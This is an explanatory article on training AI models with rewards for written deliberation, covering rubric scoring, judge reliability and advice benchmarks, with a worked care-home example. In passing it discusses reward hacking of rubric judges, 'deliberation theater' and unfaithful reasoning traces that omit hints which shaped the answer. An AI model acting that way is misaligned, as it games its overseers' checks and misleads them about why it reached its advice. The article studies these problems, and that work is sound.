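# Rewarding Written Deliberation to Improve AI Advice

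## What does it mean to reward deliberation, and why do it for advice?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many recent models write at length before they answer. This preliminary text is the *reasoning trace*, and users often see only a summary of it, or nothing at all. The *final response* is the answer the user receives. When someone asks for advice, the final response usually contains a *recommendation*, which is the course of action it advises, apart from the reasons given for it.

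Rewarding deliberation means training a model with a score that depends on whether it compares the options, considers the people affected and checks its assumptions in what it writes. Developers hope this will improve the model's advice, but the model may only learn to make its advice sound careful, while recommending what it would have recommended anyway.

People already ask these models questions about their own lives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and looked for users asking what they personally should do. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, around 6% of the conversations included such a question, and the most common subjects were health (27%) and careers (26%). Anthropic wrote that it is still an open question what good AI guidance means and how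 to measure it.

Suppose a user's 84-year-old father lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring, but refuses to leave his house. The user asks whether she should move him into a care home against his wishes.

The user has more options than she asked about. Her father could move into a care home now, or try one for a month. He could stay where he is with daily carers and an alarm, move in with her, or take a flat with a warden on site. The family could also wait, and agree on what would change their minds. The decision affects her father most, but it also affects her job and sleep, her partner and children if he moves in, a brother abroad who might share the cost, and the neighbour who currently looks in on him.

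The question also assumes that a care home would be safer and that the falls will continue, though a new blood-pressure tablet might be causing them. It leaves out whether the father understands the risk and can decide for himself, and whether his daughter has any legal authority to decide for him if he can't. It also leaves out who would pay for a care home, and whether he objects to every care home or only to giving up his dog.

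### How a score changes what a model writes

Reinforcement training repeatedly samples several answers to each question and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the good answers more likely (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over the texts it may write. Training moves probability from some of those texts to others.

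*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, gives a concrete version. For each question the policy wrote 16 outputs, each with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. In mathematics a simple rule checked the answer. The training program then compared each output's score $r_i$ with those of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

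Suppose four of the 16 outputs are right and score 1, and the rest score 0 (ignoring the credit DeepSeek also gave for correct formatting). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets an *advantage* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the four right outputs more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If all 16 had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that question. Lambert notes that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves some of the time.

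Lambert explains that methods in this family apply the same advantage to every token in an output, so a score on the final answer also changes the reasoning before it, whether or not each step was useful. Nobody scored the content of the reasoning in DeepSeek's first model, but its traces grew longer and began to include checking and alternative approaches, while its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training can therefore produce text that looks like deliberation without rewarding deliberation itself, at least where a rule can check the answer.

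### Outcome rewards, process rewards and rubrics

DeepSeek's accuracy score is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the answer. A *process reward* scores how the policy reached the answer. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two, describes the tradeoff between them. An outcome reward is reliable and hard to cheat if the checker is trustworthy, but it gives no direct information about which steps helped. A process reward gives finer feedback, but it usually comes from another trained model, which can be biased or badly calibrated. The policy may then find texts that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models of both kinds for its reasoning tasks for this reason.

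In mathematics, the scoring model typically learns from labels that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert cautions that these labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it leads toward a solution. This matters more outside mathematics. For example, "He has fallen twice" is a correct step, but it may not help the daughter decide.

Nobody can label the steps of care-home advice as though they were algebra. The usual substitute is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, together with a *judge*, a language model that reads the text and decides whether it meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. In the simplest of their versions the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

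$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if it does not. The result is the text's *coverage* of the rubric. A small rubric for the daughter's question might give 3 points for comparing the care home with at least two alternatives, 3 for considering why the father refuses, 2 for asking whether the falls have a treatable cause, and 1 for mentioning the strain on the daughter. A draft that meets every criterion except the last has a coverage of 8/9, or about 0.89, whatever it recommends.

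Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking an answer against a key is a special case of their formula, a rubric with one item. So the formula can reward either process or outcome, depending on the items. "Considers why the father refuses" rewards process. "Recommends against moving him" would reward an outcome, and its writer would have to know that this advice was right. Either way, the score is only a proxy for quality. As Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training optimizes the policy to pass the rubric under a particular judging procedure, which is different from satisfying the aim behind the rubric.

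### Why advice invites process rewards

The simplest reason to reward deliberation is that advice has no single correct answer to grade against. Two experienced social workers could hear the daughter's story and advise differently without either making a mistake. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios, grades reasoning instead of verdicts for this reason.

An answer key for advice would be of limited help even if someone could write one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that a reward for right answers carries no information about the quality of the reasoning behind them. This does little harm in mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) checked models' solutions to competition-style problems and found that right answers and valid reasoning almost always went together. The paper attributes this to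 the large solution space, which makes it hard to reach the correct number by bad reasoning. Right answers and valid reasoning went together less reliably when models had to pick the better of two responses, where guessing is right half the time. The care-home question, in its simplest form, also has two answers, so a reward for matching the key would reinforce a good deal of poor reasoning that happened to reach the right one.

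Waiting to see how things turn out before scoring the advice is impractical, because a training run needs scores now and the father may live another six years. The family will also never learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Worse, a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose the daughter arranges carers, has the tablet changed and fits a second banister, and her father falls on the stairs in March anyway. People find it hard not to hold such a result against the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and monetary gambles to subjects, along with their results, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result should have made no difference, but they rated the thinking as better when things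 had gone well. The first of those experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again. Ratings collected from users who already know the result would probably carry the same bias into training.

Results are still useful as evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that someone who knows only that a decision ended in disaster can reasonably suspect it was a bad one. Results from thousands of families might well show that a model recommends care homes too readily. But when used to score one piece of advice to one family, a result arrives late and is mostly noise.

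A process reward avoids these difficulties by scoring the text, which is available when the model gives the advice. But the arguments so far are only against scoring advice by its results, and they would hold even if scoring the reasoning were useless.

### Three things a reward can score

A judge can read the reasoning trace, the reasons in the final response, or the recommendation. In the daughter's case, the trace might consider the tablet, the brother's finances, and the law on who may decide for whom. The final response might mention only safety and the father's dignity, and the recommendation might be a month's trial stay. Any one of these could be good while the others are poor.

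The trace and the final response also serve different purposes. *State over Tokens* (2025), a conceptual paper on reasoning text, argues that the trace's tokens are there to produce the answer, while the answer's tokens are there for people to interpret. If training optimizes only the answer, the trace need not accurately describe in English how the model reached it. The trace can also mention influences that the final response omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined models whose prompts contained a hint towards an answer. In 55.4% of cases only the trace acknowledged the hint, while in 0.5% only the answer did. Planted hints are quite different from a daughter letting slip that she is exhausted and would like to hear a yes, but a judge that reads only final responses could still easily miss what influenced the model.

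Developers already choose between these targets. When DeepSeek later trained for helpfulness, it scored only the part written for the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It scored the reasoning as well when checking for harmful content. Gunjal and colleagues scored the response.

Much of the confusion about rewarded deliberation comes from treating evidence about one target as evidence about another. If a rubric-trained model's final responses cover more of the considerations physicians care about, that is evidence about the reasons users read, and the recommendations may not have changed. A trace that omits something that influenced the answer is a poor guide to how the model works, but the advice could still be sound. Conversely, a better recommendation doesn't prove that the reasoning printed above it caused the improvement.

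The targets are harder to separate in training than in analysis. Even if the judge scores only the trace, the update also affects the recommendation that came with it, for better or worse, because every token of an output usually gets the same advantage.

### Two hypotheses

Suppose a developer trains a model on a rubric like the one above and the model's coverage goes up. The recommendations may have improved because writing out the alternatives and doubtful assumptions brought in considerations that changed the advice and made it fit the user's situation better. Or training may have produced *deliberation theater*, text that reads as weighing and checking but has little or no effect on the recommendation. Coverage would rise in either case, so it can't be used to tell which one happened.

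An experimenter can distinguish these two cases by altering the reasoning. Say the trace considers the tablet, concludes that the falls may well stop, and leads to a recommendation of carers at home. The experimenter rewrites that step so that a doctor has already ruled the tablet out, and has the model continue from the altered text to a new final response. If the recommendation depends on the written reasoning, it should move towards the trial stay, at least in a fair share of repeated attempts. If the reasoning is only for show, the model still recommends carers and gives other reasons in place of the missing one. The size of the change is the *causal importance* of the step. Tests of *faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer, often rely on such interventions.

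A cruder version is to cut the trace short. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) did this for the choice between refusing a request and complying with it. It sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and sampled final responses from both the cut and the full traces. The refusal rate should change with the trace used and the amount kept if the trace determines the decision, but should hardly change if the decision is fixed before the trace begins. Refusal is a much narrower decision than advice, with two possible results and a good deal of training on where the line lies, so a model might decide immediately whether to refuse and still need its trace for the daughter's question.

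A recommendation can stay the same when one consideration is deleted, even if the model's deliberation shaped it. If the father had advanced dementia and had twice left the gas on, half a dozen considerations would support the same recommendation, so deleting one should change nothing. A model that changes its recommendation in response to any sentence an experimenter inserts is merely suggestible. The test is informative in close cases, when changing something that should matter (whether the father can decide for himself) affects the recommendation more than changing something that shouldn't (the breed of the dog).

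Even a clean result of that kind would establish only half of the first hypothesis, because reasoning can affect the advice and make it worse. For example, a model rewarded for naming everyone affected might give the brother abroad a say he has no claim to. To show improvement, a study also has to compare recommendations from before and after training for *appropriateness*, meaning whether the advice gets the decision right for this user. It has to judge this by criteria that played no part in the training.

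## How is written deliberation turned into a score?

*MOREBENCH* documents every step from writing a rubric to calculating a score. It mainly scores the reasoning trace, while most benchmarks of this kind score only the final response. It evaluates existing models rather than training new ones, but a developer could use its score as a process reward. The score's weaknesses would then affect what the policy learns to write.

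### Writing the criteria

Each of the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios ends in a choice between two actions. In 58.6% of them, the model advises a person. One user, a public school teacher for over a decade, is worn out and worried about money, and wonders whether to leave teaching for good when the pupils are already behind. In the other scenarios, the model itself has to act, for instance when managing a stock of medical supplies.

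The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria, a second revised them, and the research team checked the result. This produced 23,018 criteria, which the experts sorted into five dimensions. The table shows each dimension's share of the criteria and how many of that dimension's criteria 14 models from 2025 satisfied on average.

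| Dimension | What the text should do | Share of criteria | Satisfied in traces | Satisfied in final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Name the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Logical process | Explain how the considerations weigh against each other | 24.2% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Set out the possible actions and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
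| Clear process | Reason systematically and give support | 13.1% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

The averages for traces match the benchmark's model-by-model results. The paper's text gives lower averages, such as 41.5% for logical process, and does not explain the difference. In both sets, the models did worst at weighing considerations against each other, while the largest share of the criteria concerns naming them. The harmlessness average is high partly because a text can avoid giving harmful advice by giving none.

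Each criterion also has a weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 means the response is fundamentally flawed if it doesn't meet the criterion, and −3 marks a severe error. The experts gave 79% of the criteria a weight of +2 or +3 and fewer than one in ten a negative weight, so the score is close to a simple count.

The instructions to the experts required each criterion to fit most good responses to the case, whichever line of argument they take. This rule stops experts from rewarding only responses that agree with them. It also means that a rubric can seldom specify which consideration should outweigh the others, because good responses differ on that. For scenarios in which the model advises someone, the instructions even allowed criteria that a response can meet by explaining the trade-offs without choosing between them.

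### Judging the text

The judge takes the text and a single criterion, and outputs yes or no. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts grade model-written responses to 100 scenarios, then compared various models' answers with those of one expert, picked at random. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights criteria met and criteria missed equally. Coin-flipping would score about 50 out of 100 at best. They used each judge's score on its worst category of text. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 76.3, and the other expert scored 72.9. The best judge scored 77.5 but cost about 80 times as much to run, so the researchers used GPT-oss-120b.

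The judge was about as reliable as another philosopher, but the philosophers disagreed fairly often about whether a text met a criterion. The test texts were also tidy, because the researchers had told the models to write about 500 words in the manner of a trained expert. Reasoning traces are often messier. For example, the father's dog may come up early in a trace and then again after the conclusion. The judge could well be less accurate on text like that.

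Mahmoud and colleagues studied cases from medical and scientific questions in which a judge credited a criterion that stronger judges rejected. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something the text only implied as stated, or gave credit because the text was on the right topic. A judge could make any of these errors with a criterion such as "says which consideration prevails and why". A trace that ends with "his wellbeing has to come first" might pass, although "wellbeing" could mean either his safety or his wish to stay at home.

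### Adding up the score

The formula printed in *MOREBENCH* does not match the description beside it. According to the description, a text should lose points when it meets a criterion with a negative weight. But the printed formula multiplies each weight by its own sign, which turns −3 into +3, so committing the fault raises the score. Mahmoud and colleagues give a weighted sum that behaves as described:

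$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the coverage formula. The score adds the weight of every positive criterion the text meets to the absolute weight of every negative criterion it avoids. Dividing by the largest possible sum puts the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a philosopher writes six criteria for the daughter thinking of moving her father into a care home, and two models each produce a trace.

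Trace A notes that the father wants to stay in his house with his dog, that the daughter is worn out, and that he may or may not understand the risk of another fall. It compares the care home with daily carers, gives reasons for both, and ends by suggesting that the family talk it over with him.

Trace B starts with whether he can still make this decision for himself. If he can, his choice takes priority over his family's fear of another fall, because he is the one who will live with the result. If he can't, his safety comes first. The trace therefore ends with advice to the daughter to ask him to have an assessment before anyone decides.

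| Criterion | Weight | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers what the father wants | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Considers the strain on the daughter | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Considers whether the father can decide for himself | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compares an alternative to the care home | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Says which consideration prevails, and why | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises acting without consulting the father | −3 | 3 | 3 |
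| **Total out of 16** | | **13** | **9** |

Trace A scores 0.81 and trace B scores 0.56, but B is probably more useful to the daughter. She would know from B what to find out and what to do with the answer, while A leaves the question unresolved.

A would still score higher than B under a generous judge, who might decide that B has considered what the father wants and raise its score to 12 out of 16. Giving the fifth criterion more weight would help B, but B would overtake A only at a weight above 7, and the maximum is 3. Even an empty trace would score 3 out of 16, because it gives no advice and so avoids the penalty.

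Some scoring rules remove that last oddity. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 1,100 legal and financial questions with expert rubrics. For its main results, it subtracts penalties from the numerator and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. An empty text then scores 0, A scores 10/13 and B scores 6/13, so the order stays the same.

The care-home rubric is invented, but a rubric published with *MOREBENCH* gives much the same result. In that scenario, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit when a climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The absolute weights of the 20 criteria add up to 51. Three criteria, worth 8 points in total, cover whether the text states a conclusion, whether its reasoning justifies that conclusion, and whether the conclusion fits the values the text has discussed.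 A trace could earn full credit on all the other criteria, never decide between the summit and the descent, and score 43/51, or 0.84. Observing that Alex is the strongest climber earns 2 points on its own.

### What the scores track

Across the 14 models, traces scored 55.0 out of 100 on average and final responses scored 72.3. The scores did not rise with model size, although they do on most tests. In the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families, the smallest model's traces scored highest, and in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, a middle-sized model's did. For instance, GPT-oss-20b scored 57.7, while GPT-oss-120b, which is about six times larger, scored 50.8.

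*MOREBENCH* suggests that larger models can do more of the work without writing it down, while smaller ones have to spell out steps that a judge can then credit. The trace lengths partly fit this explanation. GPT-oss-20b's traces averaged 2,338 characters, compared with 1,272 for the larger GPT-oss model, and in the Claude 4 and Qwen3 families the smaller, higher-scoring model also wrote more. But GPT-5-nano wrote the longest traces in its family and scored lowest, and the best-scoring Gemini model wrote the shortest. If this explanation is right, a trace score partly measures how much a model needs to write, which is a strange thing to reward.

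The benchmark also has a length-corrected score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters. This changes the ranking a great deal. GPT-5's traces drop from 61.3 to 15.7, while those of Claude Opus 4.1, which are a third as long, only drop from 50.9 to 40.0. The largest model now comes first in every family except Gemini. But the correction is severe, because a trace that doubles in length has to double its coverage to keep its score. A trace that already covers more than half the rubric can't do that, however good the additions are.

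Trace scores are also hard to compare between companies, because the judge read the actual traces of open models but generally read company-generated summaries for closed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces, the lowest of all, and 74.3 on its final responses, which is above average. One of its published traces contains statements about evaluating the impact on stakeholders and developing an implementation plan, but little about what the impact or the plan is. It reads like a progress report on reasoning that isn't shown, so the model's low trace score may reveal little about how it deliberated.

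Trace scores also had no clear relation to four other measures: users' preferences between chatbots, a broad test of expert knowledge, competition mathematics and programming. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Because the study covered so few models and used summaries in place of some traces, these figures can't establish that moral reasoning is a separate ability.

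For advice, the more important comparison is between a model's traces and its final responses. With the length correction, the two scores had a correlation of 0.47, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). Without the correction, it was 0.21, which is easily compatible with no relation. Some of the higher figure may come from the correction, since a model that writes short traces and short responses gains on both scores. The two Claude models, which have some of the shortest traces and the shortest responses, do well on both.

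*MOREBENCH* treats the 0.47 as a sign that traces are moderately faithful, which is a generous reading because the calculation uses one pair of averages per model. It can show that models with high-scoring traces tend to have high-scoring responses, but not that any particular response drew on the trace before it.

### Do the criteria pick out good reasoning?

The researchers checked their rubrics against traces that people had written. For 30 scenarios, six experts each argued for a randomly assigned conclusion at three levels of quality, in about 500 words. The low-quality version was meant to resemble the work of an average middle-school pupil, and the high-quality version that of a trained philosopher. Five other experts wrote high-quality traces for the opposite conclusion.

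The three levels received significantly different scores. The high-quality traces scored 0.53 for one conclusion and 0.55 for the other (p = 0.56), so the rubrics showed no sign of favouring either side. A sample of 30 would miss a small bias, but the result is still reassuring for anyone who wants to score the reasoning and not the conclusion. It also confirms that the score doesn't measure whether advice is appropriate, since two traces can recommend opposite things to the same person and score equally well.

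The test of quality is less convincing. Writers of the low version were told to decide quickly, ignore important considerations and miss the perspectives of many of the people affected. The rubrics count these same things, so the low traces were bound to score badly. Nobody tested for deliberation theater by writing a trace that covered every consideration and then drew a conclusion unconnected to them.

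The philosophers also scored low. At their best, they did slightly worse than the average model trace, at about the same length, and much worse than the top model, a small Qwen3 that scored 70.3. Perhaps the model reasons better. Another possible explanation is that someone arguing for a conclusion uses most of the 500 words on the argument, while a model's trace covers more considerations.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates the models. They say it compares different tasks, because the philosophers listed everything worth considering in a case while the models answered the question. So they had models write rubrics too, for 100 of the scenarios, and used the same judge to check how much of each human rubric appeared somewhere in the model's. The rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the human content, while the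 same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72 out of 100.

Longer lists helped, and GPT-5.4, one of the three, wrote about 36 criteria for each scenario, compared with the philosophers' 23 or so. But much smaller models did nearly as well. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its answers scored 54. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify what is morally relevant in a case. If so, a reward for naming considerations mostly teaches a model to write down what it could already identify.

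Zhu and Lazar agree that listing considerations is not the same as reasoning. For them, reasoning means organising the relevant considerations into a coherent analysis, and a good analysis can leave some out. They distinguish four abilities: noticing morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those against each other, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Their rubric-writing test bears on the first two. They concede that the rubric method falls short on the last, because someone would have to check whether the recommendation fits the argument, and a list of separate yes-or-no criteria doesn't do that.

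Their second complaint is that many criteria break the rule of generality. They had GPT-5.4 check the benchmark's 11,450 public criteria, and it found that 5,043 (44%) broke the rule. One criterion credited an answer for explaining that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. Many good answers would never mention this, so the rewritten version credits any answer that addresses the practical implications of refusing. With all the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

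GPT-5.4 judged the criteria strictly and also failed about 31% of those that AI models had written. Two other models were more lenient, but they too judged the human criteria less general than the AI ones, so the complaint about the human criteria seems fair. But on the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. When nearly every answer meets nearly every criterion, the score hardly distinguishes careful advice from advice that is merely fluent.

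The rewriting may make criteria less demanding. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model's criterion made roughly the same point, and applied both to the same answers. The answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. For example, in a scenario about retracting a disputed scientific paper, the philosopher's criterion required the answer to consider the possible legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the model's required it only to acknowledge the legal risks. The same answer failed the philosopher's criterion and passed the model's.

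Zhu and Lazar consider this a drafting fault, because a criterion should test one thing and the philosopher's tests two. That is sound drafting advice, but the extra requirement separates considerations that influenced the argument from those the answer merely mentioned. Splitting the criterion in two would preserve this requirement, which the model's version drops.

### Mentioning a consideration and acting on it

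*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) turns that demand into a rule for writing criteria: "Test action, not acknowledgment." The benchmark has 223 professional tasks, such as answering an acquisition offer or planning layoffs, and the judge reads only the final output, not the trace. Under the rule, a response gets credit for proposing a way to reduce a risk, but not for predicting the risk. A companion rule requires the response to explain why something matters, not just say that it does.

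In the care-home rubric, "considers the strain on the daughter" would become something like "recommends a step that would reduce the strain on the daughter", such as paid cover at weekends. Trace A only mentions that she is worn out, so it would fall from 13 to 11 points. If the criterion about the father's wishes became "recommends a way to preserve what he values about living at home", A would fall to 8, just behind B, because it only suggests a talk. The rewritten criteria reward considerations that appear in the recommendation, although a model could still meet them by adding a sentence about weekend cover to advice it had already settled on.

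Maloo also changes how the points add up. Every task has five mandatory criteria, and a response that fails any of them scores zero. A response that passes them all gets

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar{g} + 0.25\,\bar{i}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the share it meets of five criteria that are good to have, and $\bar{i}$ the share of five more that mark an ideal answer. Unlike in a weighted sum, a response can't make up for missing the main point by being thorough about everything else.

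A weighted sum might have rewarded responses for thoroughness even when they failed the mandatory criteria. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models, passed the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks. On the 158 tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. In one task, a job candidate mentions a rival offer of $210,000. The file contains several hints that she is exaggerating, but models typically take the figure at face value and work out a counter-offer. Most of what they write about the counter-offer could still be competent.

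If "says which consideration prevails, and why" were mandatory for the daughter's question, trace A would score 0 and trace B would score 0.40, the minimum for passing. If the father's wishes were mandatory too, both would score 0. Scores under a gate therefore depend heavily on who chooses the mandatory criteria. In *KWBench*, one person chose them, working from drafts by several models, and some of the choices are contestable. In one task, the staff of a struggling company petition for a 40% pay cut for everyone instead of layoffs, and a response can pass only if it recommends the layoffs. That criterion rewards an outcome, and it penalises any adviser who has a good reason to side with the staff. The benchmark also has no human scores for comparison and relies on a single judge.

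Akyürek and colleagues use a milder method. Their weights run from −10 to +10, with the top three values reserved for things a response must include to address the question. An expert could give 10 points for saying which consideration prevails and leave the other weights as they are. Trace B would then score 16/23 and trace A 13/23, so neither would drop to zero. Other lawyers and finance professionals reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them, but they checked whether each was accurate, relevant and well constructed, not whether most good answers would meet it. Some of the criteria still reward quantity, such as one for a question about bank liquidity that gives 10 points for listing at least three numerical warning signs.

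*PRBench* is in some ways closer to everyday advice than the philosophers' dilemmas. Nearly half of its legal questions are the kind a person without legal training would ask. Its rubrics grade the final response. For financial questions, they include a category for showing the steps and data behind an answer, so that another professional could check or challenge it. In both fields, a category for handling uncertainty lets a response earn points by stating its assumptions or asking the user to clarify something. *KWBench* supplies every fact a professional would need, but the daughter's message doesn't mention the new blood-pressure tablet, so an adviser's most useful response might be to ask what her father is taking.

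## Has training on written reasoning improved final decisions?

In mathematics and medicine, adding a reward for written reasoning has raised the share of right answers by roughly one to seven percentage points over training on the answers alone. But those experiments used an answer key in both training and the final test. There is less evidence on advice, and it is mixed.

### Scoring steps in mathematics

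Research on rewarding written reasoning predates today's reasoning models. Uesato and colleagues studied step-level feedback for mathematics in 2022. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared a reward model trained on whether final answers were correct with one trained on labels for individual steps.

A language model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The 224 questions came from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams, all released after the language model's training data was compiled. The reward model that scored steps picked correct answers more often than the one that scored outcomes, and more often than a majority vote among the solutions. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the more precise feedback that step labels provide.

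But the reward model only chose among existing solutions, and the model that wrote them was not trained on the scores. Step scores could be good enough to choose between drafts and still fail as a training reward, because training pushes a policy toward whatever scores well.

### Trials with an answer key

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, tested a reward based only on the reasoning trace. They had one model solve mathematics problems and write criteria for its own traces, such as avoiding tangents after a certain point in the solution. A separate judge decided which criteria each trace met.

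A model can easily invent useless criteria, so the training program filtered them out. It sampled several attempts at the same problem and kept a criterion only if some attempts met it and others didn't, and if meeting it correlated above 0.2 with getting the right answer. Suppose four of eight attempts are right. A criterion met by three right attempts and one wrong one has a correlation of 0.5, so the program keeps it. It drops a criterion met by two of each, because the correlation is zero.

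In one experiment, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for right answers and trained only on the trace score. Accuracy on two mathematics competitions still rose throughout training. When they replaced the trace scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, accuracy didn't improve and dropped suddenly at around 200 training steps. So the gain came from what the scores measured, not just from further training.

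This is the clearest evidence that a reward on the trace can improve the final answer. But the trace reward depended on the answer key, which was used to select the criteria. The model was learning to write in ways that went with right answers on that same problem. Nobody can select criteria this way for the daughter deciding about her father's care, since that would require several attempts at her question and a record of which ones gave her the right advice. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works where answers can't be checked.

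The model also received a reward for writing criteria that passed the filter. With this reward, the correlation between meeting the criteria and answering correctly rose, and the trace score became harder to earn. Without it, the model's traces met more and more of the criteria, but the correlation stayed flat. This is a bad sign for a fixed rubric, such as a philosopher's list for the care-home question, because a policy's score may keep rising long after the list has stopped separating good answers from bad ones.

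Medical questions are somewhat closer to advice, since the model has to apply general knowledge to a particular person. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that could search medical literature before answering. They worked with clinicians to write criteria for five parts of the work: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and reviewing the decision. They started with 26 criteria and merged or dropped the redundant and uninformative ones, leaving 15.

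The judge scored each step only on the criteria relevant to it, and the training program compared it with steps that other attempts had taken in a similar situation. The advantage of step $k$ in attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + \lambda A_{i,k}^{P}$$

where $A_i^{O}$ comes from whether the final answer was right, $A_{i,k}^{P}$ comes from the step's own score, and $\lambda$ was 0.05. The process reward was therefore a small correction to an outcome reward.

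Across seven medical tests, the smaller model averaged 41.0% with the outcome reward alone and 47.8% when the judge's scores for each step were added. The larger model's average rose from 56.5% to 61.2%. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of 10.8 points, but its results support the 5.8 in its abstract.) When the judge's scores applied to the whole attempt instead of to each step, the gains fell to 0.5 and 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that an early search then gets credit or blame for how well the model appraised the evidence later, which the search didn't determine.

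More than half of the larger model's average gain came from a single test of medical calculations, and on one test of health knowledge that model did worse than with the outcome reward alone. The process reward also added less, 1.1 and 2.1 points, when the models had first imitated worked examples from a stronger model. Good examples may therefore be an easier way to teach some of the same things.

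One of the paper's cases shows how better reasoning could change a decision. A 12-year-old has four numb patches of skin from leprosy. An untrained model recommends three drugs, the treatment for adults with more extensive disease. The trained model notes that the more extensive form starts at six patches, applies the rule to this child, and recommends two drugs. Zhang and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their criteria, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. They also removed the five groups of criteria one at a time, but reported the effect on reasoning scores, not on accuracy. The improvement might come mostly from better searches. Even after training, the larger model met only 19.1% of the criteria for reviewing its own decision, which is the part most like deliberation.

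Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found the same advantage for scoring steps separately in mathematics. They first examined 1,000 solutions and found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a right answer, while 49.9% of the steps were right in solutions with a wrong answer. A single score for the whole text rewards those wrong steps and penalizes those right ones.

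The researchers had a judge assign each rubric criterion to one step, and the resulting score affected only that step's tokens. To write the rubrics, they showed GPT-5 right and wrong solutions to the same problem and had it list what distinguished them. They compared this method with the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which gives the whole response one score, and with a strong training method that rewards only right answers.

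With an 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding answers alone gave an average accuracy of 67.3% over six tests. Whole-response rubrics raised this to 69.0% and step-wise rubrics to 72.5%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the same three methods gave 72.3%, 73.1% and 75.8%. Whole-response scoring, which is how most developers would score advice, added less than two percentage points with each model.

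The training also changed how the model wrote. On one competition, the untrained 8B model used about one self-correcting phrase per response and looped in 56.8% of its responses, so its loops must have been mostly plain repetition. After training on whole-response rubrics, it used 25 such phrases per response and looped in 48.1% of responses, rewriting and re-checking steps it had already done. Xie and colleagues attribute this behavior to rubrics that reward visible effort. Step-wise scoring reduced the average to 15 phrases and the looping rate to 26.5%.

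| Study | Model | Outcome reward only | Outcome and process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | 4B | 42.1% | 42.9% |
| Sheng and colleagues | 8B | 46.9% | 48.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.7B | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4B | 56.5% | 61.2% |
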